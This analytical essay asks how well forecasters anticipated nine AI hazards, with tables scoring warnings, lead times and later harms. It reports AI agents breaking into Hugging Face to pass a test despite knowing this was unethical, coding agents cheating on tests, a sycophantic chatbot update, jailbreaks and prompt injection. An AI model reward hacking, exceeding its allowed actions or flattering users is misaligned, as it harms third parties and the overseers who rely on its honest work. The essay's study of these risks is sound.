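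In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI released four sizes over nine months. It published the largest partly because it had found little evidence of misuse.

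OpenAI had not said how much misuse to expect, so its warning is hard to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more specific in his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". It described, year by year, a future in which AI propaganda grew enormously from 2024 and political camps ended up using entirely separate technology. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this". Some AI propaganda had appeared, but less than he had feared.

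He also told Collier that he was very unsure of the true effect. It might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. (The count of election deepfakes in 2024 had a similar gap, since it covered fakes and not votes.)

By early 2024, attackers were using language models to help with phishing, so the 2019 warning about impersonation was early but sound. But seven years after GPT-2 was announced, there is still no good evidence that machine-written fake news, another fear from 2019, has changed politics on a large scale.

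### Novices in a virology laboratory

By 2023, researchers were warning that chatbots could help people without scientific training to make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this idea. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but their only laboratory training was in safety. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

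The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the process.

| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
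| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. But the trial had only nine completions in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. Even ten completions with language models against five without would not have been statistically significant. Only the last of the three rows shows a significant difference, and it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

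Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that language models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the chance of success. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people without language models became more convinced the models would have helped them, while people who had them became less convinced.

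*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, concludes from the trial that knowing biology on paper is very different from being able to do it in a laboratory, but that AI may still provide some help. Experiments on computer-based tasks support the first conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Summaries often call this "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 appears to be the ratio of the odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that the help may also depend on how much the user already knows.

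Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers have published less convincing evidence about stronger ones. Reflection, an AI company, compared its model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, by having novices use them to write plans for reconstructing a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small sample and a significant outlier. But a small, noisy sample makes the result uncertain and can't support that conclusion. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter biological risk levels in their safety frameworks, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes. Those levels reflect what the companies think their models might do, and don't show that a novice has succeeded with one.

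### False, premature and averted warnings

A warning that hasn't come true may be false, premature or averted. It is *false* if the harm would not have happened even with more time and no precautions. It is *premature* if the cause is real but the technology isn't good enough yet or criminals haven't adopted it. It is *averted* if people did something that prevented the harm, often because of the warning.

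Averted warnings make it hard to learn from a quiet year. Let s be the probability that a warning is sound, and h the probability that harm follows if it is. Assume that no harm follows if the warning is unsound. After a period without harm, the probability that the warning was sound is

s(1 − h) / (s(1 − h) + 1 − s)

Suppose a warning has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound and nobody takes precautions, the chance of harm over a given period is 80 percent. A period without harm then lowers the probability that the warning was sound to 17 percent. If precautions cut the chance of harm to 8 percent, the same period lowers that probability only to 48 percent. Someone who doesn't account for the precautions will think the lack of harm has discredited the warning, when it is almost no evidence either way.

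The same reasoning gives forecasters an easy excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can credit the precautions. The best check is to look for a time or place where the precautions were missing. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 model from late 2019 onward, and no flood of fake news followed, so the staged release can't have averted one, although it may have had other benefits. Precautions can also fail quickly, as when someone leaked Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its staged release began in 2022.

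Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters in their trial, so filters can't explain why so few novices succeeded. For models of that generation, the warning that chatbots would help novices make biological weapons was at best premature. Outside the trial, companies do filter requests about these weapons, so even if no novice ever uses a chatbot to make one, that won't prove the warning was false.

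### What people think they would have known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in experiments from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was false for three of the four groups.

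In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

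In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than people who really didn't know. In a third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and overestimated those answers by 8.7 points. Another study used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. People estimated the chances of various events beforehand. For the events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had.

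FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The bias may therefore be less reliable than the original experiments suggest.

A jury deciding whether a company should have foreseen a user's suicide is in much the same position as the students in the third experiment. A dated document protects against false memories, but it protects less well against hindsight changing which facts seem important. A reader who knows what happened can pick one sentence out of an old paper and find it much clearer than anyone did at the time. This is mostly not a problem with Østergaard's 2023 editorial on delusions, because he described the imagined patients in detail.

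### The genie and GPT-4

A dispute about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has warned about superintelligent AI since long before language models, centres on rereading old documents. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a genie asked to get someone's mother away from the centre of a building. The genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety, because the wish left out most of what the person cared about. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

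GPT-4 doesn't usually behave like the genie or the broom. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that MIRI should therefore conclude that *value identification*, one part of the problem, is easier than it had claimed. Value identification means obtaining a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement.

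According to Barnett, MIRI usually replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he claimed that MIRI had considered it hard both to specify human values and to make an AI pursue them, and that it now mentioned only the second difficulty. Others objected that a rough, human-level judgement of values might be good enough for GPT-4 but fail badly in a far more powerful system, which would exploit any errors much more aggressively.

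The record partly supports both sides. MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that a system had to be built to pursue people's intentions as well as work them out, so its reply predates GPT-4. But Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences safely "would be no easy task", which supports Barnett. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

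Barnett himself didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at "functionally similar tasks". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is arguably such a failure, since the agents attacked another company to pass a test. But the agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This fits both Barnett's view that models can tell good outcomes from bad and MIRI's view that knowing the difference isn't enough.

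The early writers therefore deserve credit for expecting AI systems to pursue an objective at other people's expense, but less for their explanation of why this would happen. They most often illustrated objectives that left out things the system had no way of knowing people wanted, whereas the coding agents that cheat on their tests usually know what people want. Describing both the broom and these agents as having "misspecified goals" makes the old forecast look closer to current failures than it was.

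Critics of large language models have a rival claim to foresight. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021, nine months before DeepMind's taxonomy. They argued that a language model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They thus anticipated the mistake of lawyers who later trusted fluent descriptions of invented court cases.

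Several of the other points in *Stochastic Parrots*, such as the bias in text from the web, described harms that researchers had already documented, so they were not predictions. The paper also warned that extremists could mass-produce text to attract recruits, a concern similar to OpenAI's unproven fear of 2019. The paper's account of how models work gave readers no reason to expect a group of agents to organise a break-in. Supporters of MIRI and of *Stochastic Parrots* can both point to successes, partly because neither group wrote down what would count as a failed prediction.

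### Forecasts written to be checked

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is easier to test because it assigns developments to particular years. He predicted that by 2023 companies would spend more than $100 million on training a model and earn enough to recover the cost. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care more about running models for longer before they answered than about making them bigger. Both views were unusual in 2021 and turned out largely correct. He foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China too, but expected them in 2024 instead of 2022. Besides his errors about propaganda, he expected new chip factories to be built sooner than they were and wrongly predicted AI assistants that play video games with their users.

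Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) said that Kokotajlo had got everything right, but immediately listed exceptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, was by then working with Kokotajlo on another forecast. An outside reader graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's essay and judged 19 completely correct. The share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

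The other forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
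| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead over competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI Futures Project estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario for each numerical prediction. Its overall figure was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged over categories instead. This gave the lower figure, but readers have to trust that the group would have used the same method if it had given the higher one.

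The group judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on track, and admitted that one had already been true when it was published. One prediction directly about hazards was that real-world use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 looks like a counterexample, but a footnote had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and the group couldn't decide whether users had encouraged Grok's.

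Outsiders have questioned the weights and the criteria. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that progress there was far below 65 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the low figure came mainly from a lower estimate of the starting point in April 2025, and that growth since then was close to what they had expected. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a LessWrong reader pointed out that revenue and test scores can be graded rigorously, while a claim that a model is "aligned" can't be tested until something goes wrong.

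A good score for 2025 is also weak evidence that the scenario's most alarming part, which takes place in 2027 and later, is correct. A forecaster could predict revenue and programming test results accurately and still be wrong about whether AI systems will escape human control.

### When to accept a claim of prediction

Crediting a prediction first requires a dated record that others could read before the harm happened. Private correspondence is weaker evidence, which is why Preamble's claim to have found prompt injection first rests partly on trust. Later revisions don't count. The *AI 2027* timelines grew longer during 2025, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them slightly, but a grader should use the dates in the original.

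The document also has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people a definite hypothesis to examine. OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses would fall short of this standard, even though one of its items came true.

A single success should be read alongside the same person's other forecasts. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists all of its annual predictions since 2018. Of the 69 graded by July 2026, 33 (48 percent) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Most of the predictions were of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. A forecaster could score much higher by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen, but those forecasts would be of little use.

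Someone other than the forecaster should grade predictions, preferably by rules fixed in advance. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) assesses a well-known 2024 essay of the same name. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Comparing forecasters also helps. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but so did respondents to a separate survey, who predicted a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on such tests. A judge who shares a forecaster's view of how fast AI is advancing may therefore also share the forecaster's mistakes.

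## What separates the hazards that were foreseen from those that were not

Forecasters described at least part of eight of the nine hazards in advance. The table below gives the answers to the five questions for all nine. "Partly" means that the warnings covered only some of the harm or only one of its main causes. A response counts if someone changed a product, a test or a rule before the harm became widely known.

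| Hazard | Kind | Cause | Setting and victims | Scale and timing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Deepfakes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cyberattacks with AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Jailbreaks | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
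| Delusions, dependence and suicide | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Emergent misalignment | No | No | Open | Open | Partly |
| Invented facts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Brundage and colleagues described fraud by video call six years ahead, but people were already making sexual deepfakes when their report came out, so deepfakes mostly score "partly". Anyone inferring jailbreaks from research on altered images had to extend it from pictures to conversation on their own. Prompt injection scores "yes" twice because of a question that one person posted four months before pranksters hijacked a Twitter bot. Emergent misalignment has no known victim, so two of its answers are open. Its first two scores reflect what people had written before the November 2024 experiment, and those first two would change to "yes" if the February 2025 preprint counted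 as a warning.

Forecasters were much better at predicting what would go wrong and why than where, when and to whom it would happen. With yes scored as 1, partly as 0.5 and no as 0, the average is 0.78 for kind of hazard, 0.67 for cause, 0.38 for setting and victims, 0.13 for scale and timing, and 0.33 for response.

Part of this decline follows from logic. Nobody can name a hazard's victims without having the hazard in mind, so setting can hardly score higher than kind. But this doesn't explain why none of the six hazards whose kind forecasters got right has a full yes for setting. It also doesn't explain the low score for response, since a company can act on a vague warning.

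The pattern fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that nobody can foresee the need to control a technology while it is still easy to control. The second half is that control becomes hard later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason for this, which is that some people by then have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

Wide use does not always make an AI hazard harder to fix. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update within days, even though ChatGPT was already a mass product. Prompt injection has been much harder to fix because it comes from the design of language models, and it was probably no easier to fix in 2020, when few customers used them.

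### What follows from the training objective

Reward hacking and invented facts are among the hazards that forecasters understood best, and they could work out both from what the system learns to do. An agent that learns to raise a score will raise it by any means it finds, and a model that learns to produce likely text will produce some that is likely but false. Forecasters can identify the kind of hazard and its cause this way, but not who will be harmed, such as lawyers or stroke patients, because a training objective does not describe the people affected. This may be one reason for the gap between the columns.

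Prompt injection is the counterexample, because it follows just as directly from the fact that a language model reads all its input as one stream of text. Researchers had known that fact for years and used it to study what a model would learn, but hardly anyone asked who else might write part of the input.

### Where there is no theory of generalisation

Emergent misalignment depends on how training on code affects a model's answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about dinner parties, and no theory predicted any such effect. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had described the general difficulty. A developer can use a model's size, training data and computing power to forecast its average error in predicting text, but specific abilities are much harder to forecast, just as one day's weather is harder to forecast than the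 season's average.

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow is GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1 percent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear just as suddenly, and that tests on small models could miss them. Emergent misalignment partly supports this warning, since training on insecure code had almost no effect on the small GPT-4o-mini.

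A sudden jump may still have been predictable, however. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability q, so it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. As q rises from 22 to 43 to 93 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 1 to 8 to 80 percent. Someone who had counted correct digits instead of correct answers would have seen the ability coming. GPT-3 may not have improved in this way, but the example shows that a surprise can come from the choice of measurement.

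People can also foresee a failure without a theory if they have seen enough similar ones. Nobody can calculate which sentence will get past a chatbot's refusals, but defences for image classifiers had been broken so often that people had reason to expect refusals to fail too. They had no similar record of failures from which to predict emergent misalignment.

### Precedents and motives

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge thought experience with similar decisions could prevent big mistakes even when people knew little about a particular technology. The record on deepfakes supports him. Chesney and Citron expected most victims of fake sex videos to be women because most victims of cyberstalking already were. Phishing also had a long history before language models made it cheaper to personalise.

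Few hazards had better precedents than prompt injection. Programmers had dealt with SQL injection for more than two decades, and Hardy had described the confused deputy problem in 1988. These precedents didn't help until someone who knew them looked at a product built on GPT-3. A precedent is much easier to find after the harm has occurred, when people know what to look for.

Forecasters can use an attacker's motive to predict a hazard that has no precedent. Brundage and colleagues could forecast cheaper and more personalized attacks without knowing how the software would work, because criminals want money and attack more people when each attack costs less. The same reasoning failed when there was no criminal, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. It can also mislead forecasters. Propagandists had an obvious motive to flood elections with deepfakes in 2024, but crude forgeries were good enough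 for their purposes.

People can overlook misuse even when the motive for it is obvious. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers had described in the documentation of their models on Hugging Face, 967 risks from researchers' frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers gave them proportionally less attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because human behaviour is hard to predict. That is a weak explanation for fraud, since it is easy to predict that some people will try to steal.

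The comparison measures emphasis more than foresight, because one entry in a list is enough to show that someone foresaw a risk. About 85 percent of the model documents with a section on risks contained no real information about them, often because the developer had left the standard template unchanged, so these documents don't show which risks developers could have thought of. The AI Incident Database, in turn, probably contains too many cases of deliberate misuse, because it relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*).

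### Harms that need many users or long conversations

A developer can test a product on perhaps a few thousand people before release. Suppose a harmful pattern appears in 0.07 percent of users each week, the share that OpenAI gave for possible signs of psychosis or mania. A one-week trial with 1,000 people would have a 50 percent chance of including no such user. The developer would need about 4,300 people for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise the signs and work out whether the product had contributed to them. A one-week trial of any size would miss a pattern that takes months to develop.

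Slow harms can stay hidden even after an AI system is released. Hoffmann notes that incident databases hardly capture the effects of AI companions on human relationships, because these effects rarely occur as a single event.

Measuring how common a rare harm is requires large numbers of users, but one person can be enough to suspect it. Østergaard described chatbot-linked delusions in 2023 without any usage data. He knew his patients and had tried ChatGPT. OpenAI's testers also sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update before hundreds of millions of people had used it.

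### Products that did not exist yet

DeepMind researchers began their list of language-model risks in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. None of its 21 entries is about jailbreaks, prompt injection or sycophancy. The omission of jailbreaks is understandable, because no chatbot with trained refusals had yet reached a mass audience.

That excuse is weaker for the other two papers. Weidinger and colleagues devoted one of their six risk areas to conversational systems, so they could imagine the product, and companies were already selling products based on GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that used a fine-tuned GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to the model. This was close to prompt injection, but Ganguli and colleagues used it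 in February 2022 to show that a product built for one purpose can retain all of a model's abilities. They did not discuss how a stranger could use the same opening against the product's owner or another user.

Forecasters can consider where a model might be used before there is a finished product. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing how well a model must perform in a particular setting with how well it can realistically perform there. A voicemail transcript is useful even with several mistakes, whereas a court transcript has to be nearly perfect. This comparison might have drawn attention to the risk of errors in medical notes before anyone used Whisper to write them. Saxena and colleagues developed the method from 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them harmful, so they already knew the outcomes. They also excluded deliberate misuse. The method might miss sycophancy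 too, since users can think a flattering chatbot is performing very well.

Old lists can also shape new ones. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a much larger catalogue from MIT, took DeepMind's taxonomy as its starting point, partly because researchers cited it so often. Its compilers kept that structure and added a seventh area, on the safety and failures of AI systems. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that checklists of this kind may narrow people's idea of which harms to consider. A checklist for a program built to tell whether product reviews are positive or negative would have had no reason to mention suicide, but they note that others later used such programs to predict whether someone was suicidal.

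### Knowledge in another profession

For several hazards, the people who could have predicted the setting didn't build or test language models. Psychiatrists knew that agreeing with a delusion can strengthen it, lawyers knew that judges and opponents rely on citations being real, and software engineers knew that attackers can exploit a program that mixes data with commands. This explanation fits the low scores for setting better than the others do, because the people who know a setting well are usually those who work in it.

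Sycophancy doesn't fit the explanation that other professions knew about the hazards AI developers missed, because OpenAI's own staff knew of the risk. Jailbreaks don't fit it well either, because the people who had spent a decade breaking classifiers were machine-learning researchers. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit because no profession knew about it.

The explanation is also hard to disprove, because after almost any accident someone can find a profession whose members might have seen it coming. Those members could still have missed it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, admitted that he had never considered prompt injection. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend asking who could foresee a harm and involving outside experts while a system is still being designed. This is good advice, but a developer still has to guess which experts to ask.

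### Unforeseeable or not looked for

In a 1936 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton gave several reasons why actions have unanticipated consequences. People may lack knowledge, wrongly assume that what worked before will work again, or want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. Emergent misalignment went unforeseen mostly because of a lack of knowledge. Researchers made the second mistake when they expected attacks on chatbots to resemble earlier attacks that made small changes to a picture. OpenAI came close to the third when it trusted favourable ratings over its testers' doubts.

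Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences, which are not the same as unintended ones. OpenAI did not intend to release a sycophantic model, but it had anticipated that one was possible. Hoffmann similarly places harms on a scale from the truly unforeseeable, through negligence, to reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. She adds that outsiders usually can't tell where a case belongs because they can't see how a company made its decisions.

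They can at least ask whether the necessary knowledge and tools existed before the harm, and how much it would have cost to use them:

- *Prompt injection* needed access to GPT-3 and one typed sentence. Customers had that access from June 2020, although the attack may have worked less reliably on the earliest versions.
- *Chatbot-linked delusions* needed a few prompts based on the descriptions that Østergaard published in August 2023.
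- *Sycophancy* in the GPT-4o update needed a comparison of the old and new versions on an existing test.
- *Invented court cases* needed a lawyer to ask ChatGPT for precedents and look them up.

In these four cases, nobody with the power to act looked hard enough. Boyarskaya and colleagues would call most of them failures of imagination, a term they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke for cases where people accept that a technology will work but picture its future too simply. Clarke contrasted this with a failure of nerve, in which people can't accept that something new is possible. The sycophantic update was neither, since OpenAI had imagined the problem but had not made checking for it part of the release process.

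Testing can reveal a hazard even if nobody could have predicted it. Emergent misalignment is the strongest candidate for an unpredictable hazard, but once researchers could fine-tune a capable model, they could have found it by asking the model a few questions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Much of what was unforeseeable concerned scale and timing. In 2021, nobody could have predicted how many people would be confiding in a chatbot in 2025, or in which month an update would go wrong. But developers could have prepared for any of these four hazards without knowing when it would occur, so not knowing the date is a poor reason to call a hazard unforeseeable.

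### Nine cases and seven explanations

All seven explanations have counterexamples, and even the better ones rest on little evidence. The nine hazards are well-known cases, not a random sample, and they exclude hazards that developers prevented early or that nobody has noticed yet. The explanations were also devised after the outcomes were known, so hindsight could have made some features look more important than they were.

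An explanation could fit most of the nine hazards by chance. Suppose someone divides the hazards into well-foreseen and poorly foreseen ones, then tosses a coin for each to decide whether it has some irrelevant feature. The probability that the feature sorts at least seven of the nine correctly is (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or about 9 percent. With seven such features, the chance that at least one does this well is 48 percent. An explanation that fits seven of the nine hazards is therefore worth checking against new cases before anyone treats it as a finding.

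The scores also depend on how broadly one describes a hazard. The next table scores invented facts again from the same documents, under a broad description and a narrow one.

| Question | Broad: people come to harm by believing a language model's false answers | Narrow: lawyers file briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Yes | No |
| Cause | Yes | Partly: known for false statements in general |
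| Setting and victims | Yes: the 2021 list named medicine and law | No |
| Scale and timing | No | No |
| Response | Partly: OpenAI had built a version of GPT-3 that looked up answers | No |

The broad description scores 3.5 out of 5, the same as reward hacking in the first table, and the narrow one scores 0.5, the same as emergent misalignment. Someone who wants to praise or blame the forecasters can therefore choose the description that supports their view.

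It is fairer to decide how to describe the hazard before searching for warnings, and to make the description just specific enough that someone could have acted on it. "Language models invent references, including legal ones" would meet that standard, because a lawyer who read it would have known to look up every case. It doesn't need to include details of a particular incident, such as the airline or the court involved.

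## Who found each hazard first, and what that implies for finding new ones

A psychiatrist first described chatbot-linked delusions, and a pseudonymous user asked the first public question about prompt injection. Researchers found emergent misalignment while studying something else. The following table dates each hazard from the earliest record a developer could have acted on, so reward hacking begins in 2016 rather than with Wiener in 1960. The lead is the time from that record to the first known harm.

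| Hazard | First usable record | Discovery channel | First known harm | Lead | First developer test or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | June 2016 | Theory and laboratory experiments | July 2026, Hugging Face break-in | 10 years | 2017, human feedback in training |
| Deepfakes | February 2018 | Users, then forecasters | November 2017, face-swapped pornography | Minus 3 months | Early 2018, websites remove videos |
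| Cyberattacks with AI | February 2018 | Expert workshop | September 2025, spying operation | 7½ years | By February 2024, monitoring of hacking groups |
| Jailbreaks | December 2013, for images | Laboratory experiments, then users | December 2022, first ChatGPT jailbreaks | 9 years | Trained refusals at launch, most filters later |
| Prompt injection | May 2022 | Security researchers and one user | September 2022, Twitter bot | 4 months | Nothing reliable so far |
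| Sycophancy | September 2021 | Theory, then laboratory experiments | April 2025, GPT-4o update | 3½ years | 2022 in research, after April 2025 for releases |
| Chatbot-linked delusions | August 2023 | A psychiatrist | 2025, case reports and lawsuits | About 2 years | October 2025, announced |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Laboratory accident | None known | – | 2025, follow-up experiments |
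| Invented facts | 2020 | Laboratory experiments | Mid-2023, court filings | 3 years | 2021, in research only |

No injury from jailbreaks has a date, so their lead time ends at the first successful jailbreaks of ChatGPT. The row on delusions excludes suicide and dependence, which people began warning about and testing for earlier.

The median lead is just over three years, but it depends heavily on which documents count as warnings. For example, the nine-year lead for jailbreaks is measured from research on images, and it would be close to zero if only warnings about chatbots counted.

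Theory and laboratory work gave some of the longest warnings, but embarrassing public failures prompted the fastest responses. Reddit removed its deepfakes forum within months, the owners of the hijacked Twitter bot shut it down the same day, and OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o within four days. By contrast, GPT-3 was still vulnerable to prompt injection four months after Preamble's private email, and Østergaard's editorial on delusions appeared 26 months before OpenAI announced wider mental health tests.

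Publicity doesn't explain all of this difference, since prompt injection was also much harder to fix than a bad update.

### Imagined risks and recorded harms

Early warnings about nine well-known hazards don't show whether people generally worried about the right things. The best direct comparison of imagined risks with actual harms is still by Rao and colleagues.

The developers' risks came from *model cards*, the pages on Hugging Face that describe what a model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 and found a section on risks in 64,116 of them. GPT-4o turned each risk into a short phrase and sorted it into one of seven categories. It sorted the incidents the same way. The researchers' risks kept the categories people had already given them in MIT's repository.

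| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic output and model failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on risks they could see while building a model. Bias and toxic output made up 44 percent of the risks they mentioned but 27 percent of incidents, and failures and limitations made up 37 percent of mentions but 24 percent of incidents. Among researchers, socioeconomic harm's share of mentions was more than four times its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 percent of incidents, and Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups had a blind spot for these risks.

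The evidence for a blind spot is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, whose 17 percent for malicious use is only 5 points below 22 percent. Part of that gap may come from how the risks were sorted. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' list of 967 risks, it put 32 under malicious use that people had put in another category. Those 32 amount to about 3 percentage points, though errors in the other direction may cancel some of this, and Rao and colleagues argue that many of the 32 fit both categories.

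The developers' percentages also include copies, because they cover all 37,401 mentions of a risk, not just the 2,863 distinct ones. Ninety-six percent of the risk sections were exact duplicates. Developers who adapt someone else's model often seem to keep its warnings, so one popular paragraph about bias can count many times.

The incident database relies on the press, which may never report a gradual loss of jobs. That could explain the gap between 18 and 4 percent for socioeconomic harm. Rao and colleagues prefer this explanation and call the researchers forward-looking. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if the researchers had worried too much.

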